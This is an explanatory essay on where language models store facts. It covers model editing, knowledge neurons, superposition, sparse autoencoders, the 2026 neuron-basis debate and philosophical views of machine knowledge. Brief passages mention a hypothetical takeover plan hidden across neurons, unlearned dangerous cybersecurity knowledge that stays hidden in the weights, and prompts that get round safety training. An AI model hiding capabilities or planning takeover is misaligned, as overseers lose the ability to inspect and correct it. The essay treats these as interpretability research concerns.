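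Across all six tests, the average accuracy of the editing methods ranged from 38 to 66 per cent, depending on the model and method. Accuracy was much higher, at least 86.8 per cent in every setting, when the question used another name for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson".

Cohen and colleagues then put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. This beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, and by 29 points in the original LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. The models could often work out the consequences of a fact given in the prompt, but not of the same fact edited into the weights.

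The failures on indirect descriptions are only weak evidence against key-value storage, because a memory that looks facts up by name would fail in the same way. "The founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't contain the name "Prince", so the prompt may never produce the key that the edit changed. The failures do show that an edit can change one answer without changing everything the model has learned about a subject.

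The last row of the table has a more specific cause. ROME and MEMIT look up the new value with a key that includes the subject but not the relation, so the edit can teach the model to produce "Danish" whenever Merkel's name appears. Ye, Yang and colleagues measured this in newer Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026). Models edited with MEMIT favoured the inserted answer in 70 to 75 per cent of cases when asked about a different relation of the same subject, compared with 18 to 21 per cent when asked about the same relation for a different subject.

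Editing methods from 2025 and 2026 have not solved these problems. Ye and colleagues list attempts to train on the implied questions as well, to restrict which weights may change, and to train a second network that predicts good updates, but they judge the results on complex questions unsatisfactory. By changing only a few settings, they also outperformed a method designed to stop the inserted answer from appearing everywhere. They also see a theoretical obstacle, because an edit request specifies how to complete one statement, and infinitely many models could complete it correctly but differ in how they complete statements about its consequences.

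Edited models do better in ordinary chat than on the usual tests, which require a model to continue a phrase such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is" with the answer immediately. In a conversation, a recent model can recall the edited fact and combine it with others. Ye and colleagues report that in this setting even older editing methods often lead to correct answers to complex questions, and that more capable models do better. Much of the progress therefore seems to come from models reasoning with an edited fact, not from edits that spread further through the weights.

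### The case against knowledge neurons

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues dispute that the changed parts hold knowledge. They applied the method for finding knowledge neurons to grammar, using sentences in which BERT had to choose between words such as "that" and "those". The method identified one neuron in most of the singular cases (93 per cent of those with "this" and 75 per cent of those with "that") and another in all the plural ones. By the standards of the original work, grammatical number is as localised as a fact about a capital city.

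Switching off the plural neuron made words like "several" and "both" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which is correct before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to appear together, not a grammatical rule. Editing such neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded 2 to 48 per cent of the time.

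ROME changes answers much more reliably, but its edits can depend on the exact wording of the prompt. After an edit that made GPT-2 recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. Meng and colleagues had found that, on average, feed-forward layers act at the name and attention acts at the end of the prompt, but Niu and colleagues found that many individual facts don't follow this pattern.

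These results are strong evidence against the idea that a handful of neurons stores a fact. They are weaker evidence against storage in feed-forward layers generally, because the same weights could store both grammar and facts. "Toothache" and "tooth pain" are also different inputs with different keys, so an edit to one could easily leave the other unchanged. Whether this kind of memory counts as knowledge depends partly on how we define the word.

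### Several routes to one answer

Hochman and colleagues examined how many layers a model needs to get from "Angela Merkel" to "German", using a search with two operations, locking and isolating.

Locking freezes the name's vectors from a chosen layer onwards. They also used it to measure how early a model finishes processing the name. In their illustration with the Merkel prompt, the model answers "German" once they lock the name at layer 9. The layers up to that point are enough to produce the answer, but some of them may be unnecessary.

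Isolating tests which ones the model can do without. The researchers also run the prompt "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is" and save the vectors at his name. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. They feed Merkel's embedding directly into layer 5 and give the skipped layers the vectors for Gates. The model answers "English", so this skips too much.
2. They feed her embedding into layer 4 instead. The model answers "German", so layer 4 becomes the first step of the path.
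3. They pass the output of layer 4 straight to layer 8, with Gates's vectors in the layers between. The answer is still "German", so layer 8 becomes the next step.
4. They continue until the name needs no more processing.

The vectors for Gates matter because later words attend to the name in every layer. Without them, "is" could pick up information about Merkel from the layers that the path was supposed to skip.

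The researchers ran this search on all their prompts, then searched again without requiring the path to end by the layer that locking had identified. For 80.1 per cent of the facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7 per cent in Qwen3 8B, the second search found a different set of layers that also gave the right answer.

| Average per fact | Llama, main path | Llama, backup | Qwen, main path | Qwen, backup |
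|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, including the embedding | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Layer where the path ends | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

In Qwen, 78.6 per cent of the main paths skip at least one layer. In Llama, only 33.1 per cent do, so most facts need every layer up to the end of the path. Each model still gave the right answer for about a third of its prompts when the researchers joined the beginning of the main path to the end of the backup.

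Some layers on a path only transform the vector at the name, while others must also pass information about the name to later words. In Llama, 50.1 per cent of main paths and 80.6 per cent of backups needed at least one layer of the second kind. In about 15 per cent of all paths, the first layer had to pass information on, although Hochman and colleagues didn't expect the model to have computed the answer by then. Only 12.9 per cent of Llama's main paths and 9.1 per cent of Qwen's contained a vector from which the model could write out the full name in another prompt. So models may recall a fact without first forming a clear representation of whom it is about, although this test could also miss such representations.

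The main paths don't seem to be a by-product of inserting Gates. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the latest vector for Merkel instead, the paths' average length in Llama was 5.88 steps, compared with 5.91 before. The backup paths are less certain, because they ended almost four layers later under this change, and Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses them when nobody interferes. Their search also tries only some combinations of layers, so it may have missed other paths.

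Hochman and colleagues conclude that models spread a fact over several layers, and that the common view that facts are stored in specific feed-forward layers is "simplistic and misleading". They suggest that Hase and colleagues found a mismatch because recall requires several transformations of the name's vector, and an edit can succeed by changing any necessary one. For example, an edit in layer 4 could change what layer 8 receives, so that the model outputs "Danish" even if layer 4 never stored "German".

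This can't easily explain why ROME also worked at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28 layers, where the model has probably finished processing the name. The idea that an edit outweighs the old answer fits that result better. Each explanation may be right for different layers.

### Can a distributed store still be a key-value store?

Defenders of the key-value view can accept most of these findings. Meng and colleagues never claimed that one layer holds each fact. They proposed that the middle layers add up their contributions, and conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well. Their own tracing showed almost no effect for single feed-forward outputs. Several layers could each recognise Merkel and add a part of "German":

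total = W₁k₁ + W₂k₂ + W₃k₃ + …

Here each W is the second feed-forward matrix of a layer, and each k is Merkel's key in that layer. Every term is still a lookup, and a backup route could be another group of terms.

The path experiments can't rule this out, because they treat each layer's attention and feed-forward parts as one unit. A layer may also be necessary without storing anything about Merkel. It might combine the tokens of her name, or convert an attribute into a form that later layers can use. Hochman and colleagues mention such roles, so their evidence is stronger for distributed processing than for distributed storage.

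Alternatively, each layer may transform the result of the previous one, so that "German" emerges only from the whole sequence and no layer contains a separate piece of the fact. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers could search every layer of the main and backup paths for the part of the feed-forward matrix that responds to Merkel's key and promotes "German", then remove these parts one by one and all together.

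If the store is key-value, removing one part should lower the score of "German" by roughly that layer's contribution and leave the other layers' contributions mostly unchanged. Removing all the parts should erase Merkel's mother tongue in every wording, but leave her birthplace and Macron's mother tongue intact. If the fact instead emerges from a sequence of transformations, removing one part should change what the later layers add, and no set of removals should erase this fact without damaging many others. In the strong form of the geometric view, the feed-forward layers only select attributes that are already in the subject's vector, so they should contain no parts specific to Merkel. Hase and colleagues tried to erase facts, but they changed at most five neighbouring layers at a time, so other layers could still have supplied the fact.

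## Is knowledge carried by single neurons or by directions across many?

Even if the feed-forward weights store Merkel's mother tongue, the smallest meaningful unit of that storage is unclear. It could be a single neuron, where Dai and colleagues looked for facts, or a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many neurons. Most researchers who study models' internals switched to directions from about 2022, but several groups returned to neurons in 2026.

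### Neurons with unrelated triggers

Many neurons respond to inputs that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives "poetry" and "dice" as another example from vision models.

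Single neurons seemed even harder to interpret in language models. In 2023, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) rated how interpretable the neurons of a one-layer transformer were on a scale of 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

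Polysemantic neurons make it harder to find stored facts. If a neuron that promotes "German" also responds to dice, its activation is poor evidence that the text relates to German, and switching it off will disrupt how the model handles dice.

### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the leading explanation. A model has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it represents them as directions that overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, works because most features are absent from most texts.

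Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent five topics. It can give each topic a direction, with the five directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. To check for a topic, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with the topic's direction, subtracts 0.31 and replaces a negative result with zero. The last three columns show the results for texts about one or two of the topics.

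| Topic | Direction | Chess only | Chess and DNA | Chess and Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | (1, 0) | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| DNA | (0.31, 0.95) | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Korean | (−0.81, 0.59) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baking | (−0.81, −0.59) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax law | (0.31, −0.95) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a text about chess, only chess gets a positive result, because subtracting 0.31 cancels its overlap with DNA and tax law. For a text about chess and DNA, the later layer also detects both topics correctly. But the directions for chess and Korean add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points exactly towards DNA, so the layer detects DNA instead of chess and Korean.

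This happens less often when the topics are rarer. If each occurs independently in half of all texts, 81 per cent of texts contain at least two of them. If each occurs in 1 per cent of texts, only 0.1 per cent do, so the layer can represent three extra topics and make mistakes only very occasionally.

Small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a network with 30 neurons for 400 features. When the features were common, the network represented 30 of them with one neuron each and did not represent the rest. As the features became rarer, it fitted four into three neurons, then three into two, then two into one, and later five into two, as in the table.

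In the table, the first neuron is positive for three topics and negative for two, so it would look polysemantic. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. If a layer with two neurons represents just two features, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

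If features are in superposition, researchers have to recover their directions from the activations without knowing in advance what the features are. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite each activation vector x using a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

1. The researchers run a large amount of text through the model and save the activations from one layer.
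2. An encoder converts each vector x into a list of strengths f, one for each item in the dictionary. The list is usually much longer than x.
3. A decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of x.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the decoder to reduce a loss with two parts.

In the original design, the formulas are:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b) and x̂ = W_dec f + c

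loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active items, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers keep each dictionary direction at length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

The five topics show why the penalty helps. The vector for chess, (1, 0), equals the chess direction at a strength of 1, but it also equals DNA plus tax law at a strength of 1.62 each, because their second numbers cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for chess alone and 3.24λ for the pair, so training favours chess. For a text about chess and Korean, however, the perfect reconstruction with the lowest penalty is DNA at a strength of 0.62. A sparse autoencoder can therefore make the same mistake as the model's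 later layers.

Bricken and colleagues extracted many interpretable features from their one-layer transformer in this way, and Anthropic later scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reports that the researchers found millions of features, including ones for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin and function calls in computer code. Related features had similar directions. For example, features for Alcatraz and Hitchcock's "Vertigo", which is set in San Francisco, were near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening or suppressing a feature changed Claude's replies, so the directions affect the output.

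Such features also appear to work better than neurons for studying stored facts. In *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), Chen, Cao and colleagues found that features had more influence than neurons on whether a model expressed a fact, and that their activation differed more clearly between related and unrelated facts.

### Problems with the dictionaries

The dictionaries are incomplete, and nobody knows by how much. Anthropic's researchers had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, and they doubted whether a complete list was the right goal. They thought finding all the features might take more computing power than training the model did.

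Sparse autoencoders have also been disappointing as practical tools. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on a Stanford University website, mentions that they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a set of tests for detecting concepts in a model's activations and steering its output. *The Story So Far* (2026), a commentary on Astral Codex Ten, describes researchers giving up hope of finding a single technique that would explain everything. Poor results on tests like AxBench don't show that the features are wrong, because a method can describe a model correctly and still control it poorly.

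Sparse autoencoders find features that seem meaningful even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. The usual average scores for interpretability often don't distinguish these features from those of a trained model. One possible reason is that text itself is made of sparse, overlapping features, which even a random network largely preserves. A feature that is active on names of German politicians may therefore reflect a pattern in the text rather than something the model has learned. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but showing this requires an intervention or a comparison with a random network.

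### The return to neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) reported that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Explaining a model's output with neurons therefore need not take more parts than explaining it with features, and it doesn't require a second network to find them. The researchers used neurons to trace how they cause one another's activations and the final answer.

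Nick Cammarata, who had started the 2023 project at OpenAI, made a much broader claim on 15 October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says that he and most of the field misread the original evidence for superposition. For example, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V-shaped outlines. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

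Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing during training and then comes to detect related things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who studied the neuron only after training might think its triggers were unrelated.

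In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job and 7 per cent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and in a gated layer the two sides can do different work. A neuron with a different job on each side counts as two poles with one job each, so the share with one job is higher for poles than it would be for whole neurons.

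Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The dispute over it involves three separate claims:

- People can describe what most neurons do.
- Neurons are the units with which the model itself computes.
- The descriptions are complete enough to rely on.

Evidence that a neuron is easy to describe is easy to mistake for evidence that the model relies mainly on single neurons, or that the description is complete. The model could still rely mainly on combinations of neurons, and a correct description could omit a rare and dangerous use.

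### How well the descriptions work

Cammarata works for Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The company has a commercial interest in the idea that people can understand AI models. It also had an interest in the older approach because it offered an interface and an API based on sparse autoencoders, as its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes. It discontinued both in February 2026.

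In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more systematic study of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. To test how many activations the model needs, the researchers first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in its expert layers to zero for each text, which raised the next-token loss by 2.9 per cent. If the loss was 2 before, it would rise by 0.058, lowering the typical probability of the correct token by about 6 per cent. The weakest activations belong to different neurons in different texts, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92 per cent of its neurons.

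Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron from experiments, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

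- Detection: a second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a model predicted the neuron's activation token by token from the description. The researchers removed the neuron and put the predicted values in place of the real ones. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
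- Writing new text: the descriptions made it possible to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text.

Simulation is the most demanding test because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Detection is fairly easy when the comparison passages are random. A description that only mentioned "Germany" could pick out the passages about German politics, even if the neuron responded only to the names of chancellors.

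Cammarata's 90 per cent is hard to compare with the 1.7 per cent from 2023 because the two figures differ in almost every respect. The older figure is the share of whole neurons in GPT-2 whose explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation. The newer one is for poles in a much larger and more recent model, and it depends on a judgement about whether a pole has one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks highly of the work, also says the jump was not "apples-to-apples".

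Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata applied his new approach to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. This uses the same model and counts neurons instead of poles, but the standard is different, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if its description predicts less than half of the variation in its activation.

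Cammarata also acknowledges that the percentages depend on what he counts as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, and whether these count as the same job is a matter of choice. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too generous. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

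*NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the texts that strongly activate a neuron into groups and describes each group separately, so a neuron may have one meaning or many. This avoids having to decide whether a neuron's uses count as a single job. An accurate list of those uses is more helpful than such a decision for understanding what the neuron does.

### Whether neurons are the model's own units

One reason to expect features to line up with individual neurons is that the nonlinear step in a feed-forward layer acts on each neuron separately, which may make this alignment useful during training. No such step acts separately on the individual numbers in the residual stream.

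But later components don't usually depend on one neuron at a time. Suppose a later neuron has input vector r, and earlier neurons have activations n₁, n₂ and so on, with output vectors w₁, w₂ and so on. Leaving aside the rescaling between layers, the earlier neurons contribute this much to the dot product:

r · (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) = n₁(r · w₁) + n₂(r · w₂) + …

The input to a later neuron can be described as a measurement along one direction in the residual stream or as a sum of contributions from earlier neurons. If two earlier neurons contribute 0.5 each and the later one only becomes active above 0.8, neither can activate it alone. Both descriptions are exact, so the choice between neurons and directions depends on which gives the simpler account of what the model does.

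Cammarata's best evidence that neurons give the simpler account comes from image models. After he made standard improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, while those in the larger versions distinguished many types of car. This is evidence against the idea that lack of space forces a network to combine unrelated features, because the smallest versions should then have had the most confusing neurons.

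This is a serious challenge to superposition as an explanation of what happened in InceptionV1, but it is weaker evidence about facts in language models. An image classifier can merge types of car into one category with little harm, whereas a language model that merged Merkel with Macron would give wrong answers.

Evidence from another image model, however, favours directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an older network, with the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on these directions captured more of the network's behaviour and were easier for people to understand.

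*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name.

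In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, so the layers seem to share a common code. A neuron like the one for "John" is polysemantic judged by its inputs but not by its output. Part of the disagreement with earlier studies is therefore about whether to describe a neuron by its inputs or its output.

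### What a description can leave out

Nanda's other main objection is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but it is hard to guarantee that they have found everything. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. Accurate descriptions of each neuron on its own might not reveal the plan.

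In a model with a million neurons, and therefore two million poles, the 2 to 4 per cent that nobody understands would still be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. The descriptions of the other poles are least precise for weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its observed range. Removing the weak activations raised the loss only slightly on average, but the effect could still be large on a few unusual texts.

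In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters argues that the choice of test texts is decisive because interpretability is mainly meant to anticipate what a model will do in new situations, and most ordinary text contains few of these. The blogger suggests testing explanations of a model on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get round its safety training. A useful explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

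### Facts spread over related neurons

Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which fits the evidence for backup routes through other layers. However, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. For example, the contributions to "German" might come from neurons for Germany, German politics and the German language, each of which makes sense separately.

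If this holds widely, a fact doesn't have its own neuron, but the neurons involved can still be interpreted. A neuron for German politics would be active for both Merkel and Helmut Kohl, so a description of it doesn't reveal what the model has stored about Merkel. A fact about her would lie in the connections from her name to a particular set of neurons. This would also explain why removing a few knowledge neurons from BERT weakened the right answer without eliminating it.

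The neurons for different relations may be hard to separate. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2026) examined neurons that seem to belong to a relation such as "mother tongue". Different relations shared neurons even when shared subjects couldn't explain the overlap. The number of relevant neurons varied between relations. The results also changed with the internal signal that the researchers used to select neurons, so a list of neurons for a fact or relation partly depends on the method used to produce it.

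In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. So a model that no longer answers "German" may still have all the connections that once produced that answer.

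## Four views of what kind of knowledge this is

A model's answers also don't fully show how its knowledge compares with ours, because a person and a model can both name German as Merkel's mother tongue but reach that answer differently. Four views have shaped the debate about this comparison. The connectionist and symbolic views disagree about the form of human knowledge. The grounding view is about what gives words their meaning, and the tacit-knowledge view is about when a system knows a rule. A person can hold more than one of these views because they answer different questions.

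### The connectionist view: both kinds of knowledge are learned features

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of the connectionist view. Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*, quotes him as saying that "we understand language in much the same way as these large language models". His argument is roughly this:

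1. People know what a word means because they have learned features for it, and the connections between their neurons determine how the features of different words interact.
2. A language model also learns features and their interactions, and stores them in its weights.
3. Understanding a sentence consists of turning its words into features and letting these interact.
4. Therefore, people and models have the same kind of knowledge, even if they acquired it differently.

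In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by Mounk, Hinton gives the example of "cat", whose features include being animate, hairy and about the size of a breadbox. "Dog" shares many of these features, so the two seem similar to us without our having to reason about it.

The idea combines two older theories. In one, a word's meaning is a set of features, and in the other, it is the word's relations to other words. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed that a network can learn the features from the relations. Hinton used two family trees with the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to pick out the right people. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no clue about anyone's age, nationality or relatives.

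The network had to represent all 24 people with six hidden units. After training on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, one unit mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. With these features, the network could use the same weights for many facts. For example, if a person is old and the relationship is "husband", the answer must be old too. Hinton called such a rule a micro-inference.

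He then tested the network on the four facts he had left out. It got all four right in one run and three in another. Four facts are too few to measure how well it generalises, but simple correlations couldn't have produced the correct answers, because the people in these questions had never appeared with those answers during training.

The psychologists David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Timothy Rogers extended the approach to general knowledge. Rumelhart's network takes a thing and a relation, such as "cat" and "has", and outputs what fits, such as "fur". In *Semantic Cognition* (2004), Rogers and McClelland trained it on facts about plants and animals. It learned to tell plants from animals first, then birds from fish, then one bird from another, much as young children seem to. When they damaged the network, it lost the fine distinctions first, as do people with semantic dementia, a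 disease that erodes knowledge of concepts.

Bhatia and Richie, in *Transformer Networks of Human Conceptual Knowledge*, did something similar with BERT. They trained it further on features that people had listed for various concepts, and it then reproduced many findings from 25 earlier experiments, including judgements of how typical something is of its category. Such results make the first premise plausible, but a network can match human behaviour through a different mechanism. Part of the match also comes from training BERT on people's answers.

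Critics can accept the second premise and still reject the third. Hinton defends the third by arguing that predicting text really well requires understanding it. A table of common phrases is enough to predict "chips" after "fish and", but a model can't reliably predict the first word of an answer unless it has understood the question. This is a good argument against the idea that models just look up phrases, but it doesn't show that they represent the question the way a person does.

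### The symbolic view: people combine symbols by rule

In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton complains that you can tell only whether two symbols are the same or different, whereas vectors also capture how similar two things are. Defenders of the symbolic view see this limitation of symbols as a strength, because a rule that ignores what a symbol resembles applies equally well to any name. Similarity also isn't enough for structured knowledge. Bhatia and Richie point out that simple word vectors can show that "cat" and "fur" are closely associated, but not whether cats have fur or fur has cats.

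The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic case in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988):

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and held that it is no accident.
2. If a thought consists of symbols for John, Mary and loving, arranged by a rule, systematicity follows, because the same parts and the same rule produce both thoughts.
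3. Connectionism doesn't explain systematicity, because we could just as easily build a network that can represent only one of the two thoughts.
4. Therefore, human thought combines structured representations by rule.

This leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If a network does contain symbols and rules, it is only one way of building a symbolic system, as a chip is one way of running a program. If it doesn't, it is a poor model of thought. A language model that handles both sentences correctly doesn't refute the argument, because Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could represent both and objected only that nothing about networks guarantees that it will.

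In *The Best Game in Town* (2022), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum rely more on experiments. They list six properties of a language-like format for thought, including discrete parts, logical operators and the independence of roles from what fills them. They argue that these properties tend to occur together, including in vision, in infants and animals, and in fast, intuitive judgements. If they are right, this is a problem for Hinton, who thinks the symbolic approach concentrated on deliberate reasoning and neglected perception and intuition.

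A connectionist might reply that similar things have similar vectors, so a network that learns something about John will apply it to Mary. But *Constituent similarity and systematicity* argues that such similarities can't explain systematicity in general. Its argument is about the standard networks used before transformers.

### Roles and fillers in one vector

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave a more direct reply, which was that vectors can encode structure too. Adding the vectors for John and Mary would lose the difference between the two thoughts, because the order of addition doesn't matter. Smolensky therefore multiplied the vector for each person, the filler, by a vector for the part that person plays, the role:

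M = John × loverᵀ + Mary × belovedᵀ

Each term is an outer product, as in an associative memory, but this matrix is made of activations for one thought instead of stored weights. Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved is (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying the matrix by a role returns the person who fills that role.

| Thought | Rows of M | M × lover | M × beloved |
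|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (3, −1) and (2, 1) | (1, 2), John | (3, 1), Mary |
| Mary loves John | (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4) | (3, 1), Mary | (1, 2), John |

The answers are exact because the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The same four vectors and the same operation produce both thoughts, so a system that encodes thoughts this way can represent either one.

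Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that no part of such a matrix is a symbol for John. In a symbolic system, John's symbol is present whenever the thought is, so it can affect what happens next. Their objection seems too strict, because recovering John takes only a matrix multiplication, which the next layer of a network could do. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's original complaint still applies, since a network doesn't have to use Smolensky's encoding. Whether training leads transformers to a similar encoding is an empirical question.

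Hinton had noticed a related problem in 1986. His networks used separate units for each role, so John had one pattern in "John hit Mary" and another in "Mary divorced John", with nothing to show that both were John. He proposed giving each concept one standard pattern and adding a mechanism to translate it into the pattern for each role. Transformers have a rough equivalent. The token "John" starts with the same embedding in both sentences, and the layers then adapt its vector to the context.

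### The grounding view: meaning needs contact with the world

Symbols and vectors alone don't explain how a word comes to be about anything. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) compared a system that has only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols. He proposed connecting some basic symbols to the ability to recognise things through the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from a description.

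The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this concern to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020):

1. Meaning is a relation between the form of an expression and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A model trained only on text has access only to form.
3. It is impossible to learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. Therefore, a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

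They imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to. Current models give sensible answers to many such questions, so the story no longer describes their behaviour well, but the argument doesn't depend on the story. Many current models also learn from images, so the second premise doesn't hold for them.

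Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the first premise in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They argue that much of a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. We understand "unicorn", for instance, although the word refers to nothing. On this account, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell whether it has meanings, because we can't tell from its architecture or training text.

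Hinton's family trees illustrate both sides of this dispute. The network learned to represent generations from relationships alone, which supports Piantadosi and Hill. But the two trees have the same shape, so if everyone swapped places with their counterpart in the other tree, every relationship would stay the same. The relationships therefore can't determine which family is English. Ordinary text is much less symmetrical because it connects "English" with London, cricket and thousands of other things, so it is far harder to swap words and keep every relationship the same. A defender of grounding can still ask what connects the whole system of words to the world.

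### The tacit-knowledge view: one cause for everything a rule covers

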